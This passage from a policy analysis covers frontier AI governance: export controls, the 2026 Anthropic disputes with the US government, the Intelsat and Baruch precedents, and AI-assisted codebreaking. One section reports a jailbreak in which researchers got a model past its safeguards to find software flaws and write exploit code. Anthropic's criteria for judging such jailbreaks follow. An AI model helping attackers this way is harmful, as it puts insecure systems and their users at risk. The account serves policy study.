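Hatz lists several objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is difficult to detect, it comes mainly from private developers, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Controls on materials are one example. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, but a country needs new uranium or plutonium for every bomb, whereas it can copy a trained model for almost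 nothing and run it on far fewer chips than the training took. Controls on chips can therefore slow the development of new models, but they do much less to stop an existing model from spreading.

The encryption rules are again the closest precedent for separating uses. A developer can't easily sell a model that can repair software but can't attack it. It can, however, choose its customers, as Anthropic does with security professionals. This works only while the model stays on the developer's computers. Once someone publishes the weights of a similar model, choosing customers matters much less, just as American licences mattered less once foreign companies sold strong encryption.

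Frontier AI also changes faster than any of the four earlier technologies did while governments were deciding how to control them. A 56-bit cipher was the same product in 1998 as in 1977, though it became easier to break as computers improved. Officials who decide that one AI model is safe to sell widely may face a much more capable one a few months later. The balance could then shift in two directions at once, with older capabilities becoming ordinary products while governments tighten control over the newest. A scandal could also lead to sudden controls, as one did for satellites, even if no model had become more dangerous.

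Four cases can't show that any of this will happen. If each of the four features could only be high or low, there would be 16 possible combinations, and the cases cover at most four. Many other explanations would fit equally well. For instance, nuclear technology is more destructive than the others, but it also began as a secret, government-owned wartime project, and either difference could explain why strict controls lasted. The cases are also well known partly because their outcomes were striking, and three of them come almost entirely from American policy.

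A better test of whether destructive power is what matters would be a technology that private companies developed for ordinary customers but that could also kill very large numbers of people. DNA synthesis may be one. Companies sell made-to-order DNA to laboratories around the world, and many screen orders for dangerous sequences. If governments kept strict control of it despite a growing market and many foreign suppliers, that would support the explanation based on destructive power. If they left it mostly to the companies, the wartime origins of nuclear technology would look more important.

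## How has the weight given to each property of frontier AI changed since 2019?

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version. The model could continue a prompt for a few fairly coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the smallest version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had published their own copy, which cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

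Security had gained weight at one company, OpenAI. Many researchers thought it was exaggerating the risk, and no government restricted the model. OpenAI's commercial interests were growing too, since it set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July. When governments considered AI and security in those years, they focused mostly on drones, surveillance and intelligence work. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

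### Chips and chatbots

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The American government was therefore treating the inputs to large models as a security matter before most people had used one. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe the aim of the restrictions as slowing China's military modernisation. The rules covered chips above set levels of processing power and connection speed, which officials could check more easily than a buyer's plans for the chips.

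ChatGPT mainly changed the priorities of companies and investors. UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. FactSet found that 110 S&P 500 companies mentioned AI when discussing their first-quarter results that year, about twice the five-year average.

It also made European lawmakers pay more attention to generality. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. That works badly for a model that can do both and many other tasks. By the end of 2023, negotiators had agreed on separate duties for general-purpose models.

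### Safety testing in 2023 and 2024

Heads of government took up the subject in 2023. Seven American companies promised the White House in July that they would test their models before release, and President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models. The James Madison Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given the American testing institute early access to their models since 2024.

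These governments acted mostly on forecasts. The models of 2023 had given attackers little proven help, but officials wanted tests ready before that changed. Gupta and Reddie argue that Biden's order, by using training compute as its trigger, failed to clearly define the harm that the rules should prevent.

### The turn to competitiveness

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a framework that would have controlled exports of chips and model weights, with different rules for close allies, rivals and everyone else. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal within four months, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US AI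 Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

That July, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to models. The order (*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320*, George Mason University, 2025) presents AI as decisive for "economic growth, national security, and global competitiveness". That December, the administration approved H200 chip sales to China and arranged for the government to take a share of the revenue.

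Gupta and Reddie call this "objective drift". Officials had never defined what they meant by the weaponisation of AI, so they could drop a control without showing that it was no longer necessary, and the debate became a negotiation about industrial advantage. This describes the withdrawal of the framework well, but supporters of exports also argued that sales improve security by keeping other countries dependent on American technology. A better definition would probably not have stopped a new president who held that view.

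### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Security regained weight in 2026, at first through a dispute over who controls a supplier. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that no American company had received this label before. OpenAI signed its own agreement to supply classified systems a day after the government acted.

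The Pentagon was reasonably concerned about relying on a supplier that might refuse a use the Pentagon considered essential. It could have dealt with this by buying from other companies, and it largely did. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), and Defense Secretary Hegseth was boasting that he had thrown the company out "forever". The label goes further than a cancelled contract because it can also deter the Pentagon's other suppliers from working with Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of possible "material revenue losses" from the February measures, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

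The administration then extended the principle to AI companies generally. According to Chatham House, a national security directive on 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The two sides were still in court that summer.

### The June 2026 export directive

The next clash was over public access to a model. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive work.

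| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary reviews of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign access; Anthropic shuts both models down worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
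| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The ban applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

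#### What was the government worried about?

The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

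White House adviser David Sacks said in a post, summarised by Fortune (2026), that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Sacks also denied that the controls were connected to the company's earlier disputes with the government (Tom's Hardware). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

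Concern about China may have been another reason for the ban. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes worries that an organisation had gained access to Mythos and that China could copy the model from its outputs. A ban on foreigners fits this worry better than it fits the jailbreak, which an American criminal could have used just as easily. But the Commerce Department may have banned foreigners only because that was what existing law allowed.

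#### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no extra help. Anthropic also warned that if officials withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would almost stop across the industry. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the political scientist Reddie agrees that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak.

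The government's best argument was that the next jailbreak might unlock dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic called Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from that ability. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, by a business commentator outside the dispute, also found it plausible that the new model was unusually good at hacking. If one simple trick worked, officials could reasonably wonder what a determined attacker would find. They could also restore access later, but nobody could take back an attack tool the model had already written.

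The dispute led Anthropic to propose four criteria for judging a jailbreak:

1. How much it adds to what existing tools can do.
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort an attacker needs to use it.
4. How easily others could discover it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. But it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, so it would probably score high on the other two. It could therefore alarm somebody who cared most about ease of use, but would not alarm somebody who cared most about uplift.

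On the evidence so far, Anthropic was probably right about this jailbreak. The company reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and called them extraordinarily strong. The government hasn't published a contrary assessment. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

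#### Did the law allow it?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security notes that the department regularly sends such private letters about sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one nearly this broad.

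The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer in Toronto receives answers, while the model stays on a server, usually in the United States. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers think it lacks this power now.

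The government can point to export rules that, according to the legal publication Lawfare, cover information people need to develop or use controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks. A model's instructions for an attack might qualify. That would justify blocking those instructions, but it would justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. The military intelligence rule is also a poor fit for a ban that covered Canadians.

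Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls soon afterwards, so the courts may never rule on it. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments hadn't formally reviewed the letter because the law didn't require it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies.

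#### What did it cost?

Anthropic lost sales of its newest models for about two and a half weeks, though it has not published how much it lost. Its other models stayed online. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) explains that investors worried about the longer term because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI assume that customers all over the world will buy their best models.

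FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the forecasting company's estimates from before and after the ban. Its middle estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after a stock market listing barely moved, but the low end of its 80% range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The chance of a listing by late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. Once the government lifted the controls, the low end recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic then listed in November at $1.5 trillion, so any lasting damage to its value was probably small. (Nobody can say what the price would have been if investors had never seen the government force the company to switch off its best product.)

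Fable 5 was a general-purpose product, so cutting off access over hacking concerns also affected people who used it for legal work or spreadsheets. Chatham House reports that the European Union lost its access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. Foreign security teams lost a tool for repairing their own systems. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) notes that the episode also undercut the Commerce Department's programme for exporting American AI. Foreign buyers now had a good reason to prefer open-weight Chinese models, because Washington can't cut off access to them.

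### A voluntary review system

Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before the directive, looked much gentler. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up a system with four parts:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
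3. Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.
4. Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day review, which officials shortened after lobbying, so commercial interests still carried weight. The order's definition, unlike Biden's, could cover a narrow model that was good at hacking, so a model no longer has to be general-purpose for the rules to apply.

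It is doubtful that the system is voluntary in practice. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users, and the company waited until July for permission to launch more widely. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the order in effect created a licensing system.

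A second article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme, because neither Congress nor the order provides a legal basis for one. That may be right about a formal scheme, but a private letter under export law had already taken a model offline within hours, and a developer with a product to sell can't wait months for a court ruling.

Agencies reportedly completed the review framework in early August but did not publish it. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner warns that a president could use such a system to favour friendly companies or to demand changes in what models say. He accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to add disclosure and court review. The framework was still secret in October. In *The Many Open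 Questions*, Conner (2026) writes that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds another weakness: the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It suggests that independent research centres with security clearance check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. There are good reasons to keep the test secret, since developers could train their models to pass it and enemies could learn what the NSA fears, but these reasons don't apply to the criteria for choosing partners.

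Kessler also told the committee that he expected the government to publish industry-wide rules, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). But when a lawmaker asked about rule-making, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Jobs and electricity bills

Many voters had different worries. In the November 2026 midterms, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress.

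Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. A utility that builds new power lines for them may spread part of the cost over all its customers, and the extra demand can push up the price everyone pays. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price it paid rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, and its independent monitor attributed most of the increase to data centres. Bills were already helping to decide some elections by November 2025, when Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility regulator after a campaign about power prices.

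Investors also thought about the economy, but in terms of AI's profits rather than its costs. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the autumn of 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. A family whose electricity bill has gone up can have good reason to complain even if AI makes the country richer.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, judged that AI decided votes in the 2026 election only in some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly and that strong AI laws had become much more likely. In 2026, AI became more salient as both an economic and a security issue. Security gained weight mostly in agencies that deal with hacking and exports, while jobs and household bills gained weight among candidates and voters, so neither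 concern displaced the other.

### The cryptography findings

In the autumn, AI began to threaten some of the encryption that both banks and armies rely on. RSA, a widely used method, protects messages with a very large number, the product of two primes. Anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA number, up from a public record of 829 bits at the start of the month (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*, 2026). By the usual formula for the best public method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis said many organisations with large numbers of AI chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. In November, Google DeepMind announced two further weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA.

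In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Both companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

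The NSA has mixed interests here, because it protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. A weakness known only to the NSA and two companies could be very useful to the agency. American officials tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, and have now reportedly tried to limit knowledge of how to break it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that companies should disclose such findings carefully but not slow their research, since others will probably make the same discoveries. Her argument is stronger if replacements for the weak methods are ready, because defenders can then act on the warning.

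### Framing or capability?

One explanation for these shifts comes from securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, an issue becomes a security matter when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this, which lets the authority take measures that normal politics would not allow. The simpler rival explanation is that officials saw what the models could do and responded.

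Counts of themes in laws, hearings or national strategies would help to decide between them, but nobody appears to have published a series since 2019 that separates commerce from security. Stanford's AI Index found that mentions of AI in the legislative records of 75 countries rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, but these counts don't show what the speakers cared about. Somebody could build such a series from AGORA, a database that labels AI laws by theme and includes an entry for *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

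Word counts might still mislead. Executive Order 14409 opens with praise for innovation and attacks on regulation, but every specific task it gives to an agency concerns security. An agency's budget and actions can also suggest different priorities. S&P Global reports that Kessler's bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

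Without counts, the best available test is to compare the main episodes:

| Episode | New capability shown beforehand? | Who presented a threat? | Did others accept it? | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | A modest one | OpenAI | Mostly not | None |
| Chip controls, 2022 | No single one | US government | Yes, in both parties | Broad export controls |
| Safety testing, 2023–24 | Yes, but little proven harm | Researchers, companies and governments | Partly | Reporting duties and voluntary tests |
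| Turn to competitiveness, 2025 | Yes, steady progress | Fewer officials than before | Not applicable | Looser rules |
| Supply-chain label, 2026 | No | The Pentagon | Anthropic went to court | A ban on a supplier |
| Fable 5 directive, 2026 | Yes, from April | White House and Commerce Department | Partly | A worldwide shutdown in effect |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Yes | The NSA, in private | The companies accepted some limits | A reported request to pause |

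Changes in capability don't fully explain these shifts. The 2022 controls came before any alarming demonstration by a language model, and American officials lost interest in safety during 2025 while models were improving quickly. The Pentagon's label also had little to do with what the models could do, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, later used Mythos Preview.

But capability explains the 2026 reversal better than framing does. The president who had revoked Biden's order was still in office and still disliked regulation, yet his administration changed course within months of Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos Preview. That demonstration involved systems that officials and bankers depended on. Mythos also found flaws in classified government systems, according to an AP report that HSF Kramer cites. The feud with Anthropic alone doesn't explain the June directive, because officials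 held back GPT-5.6, whose maker was on good terms with them.

In both 2019 and 2026 (the first and sixth rows), a company warned that its own model was too dangerous for general release. Governments ignored OpenAI's warning but acted after Anthropic's. The models were very different, which may explain the different responses. The comparison isn't conclusive, because AI companies were also much richer and better known by 2026, and rivalry with China had grown.

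Framing explains more about the form of the response. A jailbreak that gave little uplift led to a worldwide shutdown, partly because officials presented it as a national security threat and used a law written for such threats. Officials who saw the same jailbreak as a product defect might have given Anthropic a week to fix it.

The theory has the most trouble explaining who the audience was in the 2026 cases. The Commerce Department sent its letter privately, and Sacks explained it to the public only after the models had gone offline. The public learned of the NSA's request through the press. In both cases officials acted before persuading anyone outside the government. Defenders of the theory can reply that the audience was a few colleagues in Washington, but outsiders would then have almost no way to tell whether those colleagues had been persuaded.

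## Does international agreement become easier or harder as the stakes become clear?

In its June 2026 directive on Fable 5, the United States alone decided who in the world could use a leading AI model. Other countries would like a say in such decisions, and the United States may want them to accept limits too. Their chances of agreeing depend partly on whether they negotiate while the technology's importance is still uncertain or wait until everyone can see what it does.

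### The case for acting early

An early agreement might be easier to reach because no country yet knows whether it will win. Suppose two countries are equally likely to lead in a new technology. Without rules, the leader gains 10 and the other loses 14. With rules, each gains 2. Before the race begins, each country expects (10 − 14)/2 = −2 without rules, so both prefer the rules. Once one country is clearly ahead, it would gain only 2 by signing instead of 10.

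Early rules also face fewer opponents. A company that hasn't spent billions on a technology has less reason to lobby against limits on it, and no ministry yet has staff whose jobs depend on the technology. Armed forces give up a weapon more readily if they have never relied on it.

### The case for waiting

Leaders pay little attention to dangers that nobody can see yet. Industrial countries had depended on imported oil for years, but according to Just Security, they founded the International Energy Agency only after the 1973 oil crisis had pushed their economies into recession. Members then agreed to hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies failed.

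Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. If American leaders think AI is about as important as electricity, they will mostly care about sharing its costs. If they think AI could soon start improving itself extremely quickly, they will accept much larger sacrifices, and other countries will make more serious threats to get a share of control. The paper therefore argues that a joint project is more likely in the second situation, though in January 2026 it rated the first situation as the more probable of the two.

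Rules written early may also control the wrong thing. For example, a worldwide limit on training compute agreed in 2023 might well have used the threshold of 10^26 operations, which some frontier models now fall below.

### Intelsat

In the 1960s the United States could have built a satellite telephone network by itself, but it chose to share ownership with its allies through the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill propose Intelsat as a model for developing advanced AI.

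The American government had several motives. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race, and it already led in communications satellites. A worldwide system would also spread American influence in developing countries that might otherwise turn to Moscow. The likely alternative was a private network run by the telephone company AT&T, which would mostly have connected the United States with Europe, where the paying customers were.

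In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a satellite communications system with foreign partners. The Americans kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because they expected demands for one vote per country. In August 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Permanent agreements replaced them in 1973.

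| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Manager of the system | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a handover that ended in 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Possible, under a set procedure |

Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from telephone traffic. The United States could block any decision, but to pass fourteen kinds of important decision it needed partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed at least one European country. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not stop them if Canada, Japan and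 Australia all sided with the United States. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

The United States had given up later influence in return for early control. Everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, and it promised in 1964 to renegotiate the terms. It cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, didn't start until 1971 and stayed small.

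Intelsat's success attracted competitors. In 2000, it owned 19 of the more than 200 commercial geostationary satellites (Katkin 2005, *Communication Breakdown?*). Undersea fibre-optic cables had taken much of its telephone business, and the end of the Cold War had removed Washington's original motive. Congress ordered privatization in 2000. The process began in July 2001, and private investors bought the satellites for $5 billion in 2005.

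Some developing countries had no other international carrier, and they feared that market forces or American trade sanctions would cut them off. A small treaty organisation remained to protect their service through contracts, but it had no satellites of its own. Katkin thought these countries were very unlikely to lose service.

### Would larger stakes help or hurt an AI agreement?

Hadshar and MacAskill argue that the larger gains from AI would make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. By the market estimates they cite, 1% of the AI market is worth more than $6 billion a year, compared with about $230 million for 1% of the satellite communications market.

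The prize for going alone grows as well, so this argument needs a further assumption. Suppose a country with an income of 100 can choose between a certain 52% of the gains from a joint project and a 60% chance of keeping all the gains for itself. (Forethought's 2026 proposal would give the United States 52%. The other numbers are invented.) If extra money matters less to a richer country, the square root of its income is a simple measure of how well off it is:

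| Total gain from AI | Benefit of sharing | Expected benefit of going alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | √105.2 = 10.26 | 0.6 × √110 + 0.4 × √100 = 10.29 |
| 1,000 | √620 = 24.90 | 0.6 × √1,100 + 0.4 × √100 = 23.90 |

The country does slightly better by gambling when the gain is small, but a guaranteed half is better when the gain is huge, because the second half would add much less to its welfare than the first.

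Military power can't be divided in this way. A country can double its wealth without making its neighbour poorer, but if it gains a military advantage, its neighbour becomes relatively weaker. Two rivals with equal shares of a new weapon may be no safer than before. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that AI's greater military importance makes a deal harder. The United States would be less willing to share the technology, and its export laws might forbid it. Intelsat had trouble getting technical information about military satellites for that reason.

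They propose starting with a few trusted countries, such as the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and offering others more limited access. This would make an agreement more feasible but leave out China, the country whose restraint would matter most to Washington. The 2026 proposal would encourage China to join, but not as a founding member.

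Another objection is that a joint project would spread the technology. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data. If an AI project gave each member a copy of its model, thieves would have more places to steal it from, and the other members could not take back a copy that one had misused. Forethought suggests encrypting the model, dividing it among the founding members, and requiring two-thirds of them to agree before anyone can unlock it. That would protect the stored model, but researchers and customers who use it could still leak methods or copy its outputs. A joint project might also reduce the danger by giving its members less reason to build and publish rival models. Even so, Forethought concedes that involving more countries could make security harder.

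### The Baruch Plan

The security stakes of nuclear weapons were very clear in 1946, a year after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In March, a committee of American officials and scientists proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Under the plan, countries could still build power stations, and the United States would give up its bombs in stages.

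President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the UN, and Baruch changed it. He left much of the mining and refining to private companies, demanded swift punishment for violators, and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted Soviet uranium surveyed before the Americans had to reveal anything comparable. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of a treaty taking effect. His proposal also kept the veto and left each country to punish its own violators. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended the plan's chances.

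In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this failure "overdetermined", because several causes could each have been enough. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were already deteriorating, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Stalin had decided to build a bomb. American officials valued their own bomb because the shrinking US army couldn't defend Europe against a Soviet invasion.

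Inspection was another obstacle. Any check thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have let foreigners look around Soviet territory, which Stalin regarded as a threat in itself. A better negotiator than Baruch could have changed the order of the steps, but the conflict over inspection would have remained.

Many of the facts were unclear even though the stakes were plain. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, doubted that the Soviet Union had the industry or the uranium to catch up soon, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. American secrecy also misled the country's own planners. One military plan in January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. The March proposal relied partly on "denatured" uranium and plutonium, which would supposedly work in power stations but not in bombs. The proposal included a warning that denaturing wasn't foolproof,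 and later experience has not supported the method.

An earlier attempt at agreement had also failed. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and begin talks before anyone used it. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

### Which premises do the cases support?

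Neither case supports the idea that countries agree because they don't know who will win. In 1964 everyone knew the Americans were ahead. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, found they couldn't, and decided to get the best terms available.

Expectations about whether the lead would last seem to have mattered more. The United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it had a reason to reach an agreement while it could still choose the design. In 1946 many American officials expected their atomic monopoly to last and Stalin expected to end it, so each side thought it would do better by waiting. Hadshar and MacAskill note that an American government that expected to pull further ahead in AI would have less reason to accept a bargain like Intelsat's.

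The other two premises of the case for early agreement are better supported. The Americans hurried the satellite negotiations partly because companies planned to lay new transatlantic cables, whose owners would have wanted to fill them with calls. The Pentagon also lost little, because it could use the civilian network for ordinary messages and keep secret ones on its own satellites. In 1946, by contrast, it would have had to give up its most important weapon.

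There is also evidence for waiting. Soviet successes in space made Kennedy look for a project, and Hiroshima persuaded officials to consider plans that would have seemed absurd in 1944. Visible stakes can therefore persuade leaders to negotiate, even when the same stakes stop them from signing. The mistake about denatured fuel shows that a treaty can depend on a technical hope that turns out to be wrong. Space and nuclear weapons are only two cases, though, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying much on how a single case turned out.

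Governments have missed much of their chance to agree early on the frontier AI of 2026. Companies worth more than a trillion dollars depend on selling it, and intelligence agencies already use it. Governments could still act early on abilities that no model has yet, but they would need to describe those abilities well enough to write a rule, and persuade leaders to care about them before anyone has demonstrated them.

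### Why generality makes a bargain harder

Countries find it easier to limit a weapon that looks different from civilian goods. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspectors, because spies could recognise a battleship by its guns and armour. A general-purpose model has no such features, since the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. An inspector would need to see what its users asked it to do, and an army that showed its prompts to a rival would reveal its plans.

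Satellites became harder to control by treaty as they became more versatile. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and American officials thought their own intelligence agencies could detect cheating. By the time talks on banning anti-satellite weapons began in 1978, spacecraft could do far more, and one that could reach a satellite to repair it could also damage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, the Americans refused, and the talks failed. Worsening relations contributed to the failure, but the two countries still signed a treaty on long-range missiles in 1979, when missiles had become easier to tell apart from civilian rockets.

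This is a reason to act before a technology acquires many uses, but it applies less well to language models, which were already fairly general when governments first noticed them.

Governments could try to control training instead of use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training is suited to inspection because it needs huge, expensive data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is also more concentrated than that for nuclear materials. Each dual-use good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Inspectors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response might indicate that a chip was being used for secret training, but the check would not reveal what the chip was computing.

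Belfield assumes that the best models will keep requiring more computing power, and says his proposals would be much less convincing if better algorithms changed this. Algorithms have since become a large source of progress. Monitoring training also can't control how a model is used afterwards, because a country could train it openly in an inspected data centre and then give it to its air force. Inspections could still limit how capable new models become, but that would be a different agreement from a ban on their military use.

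### Countries without frontier models

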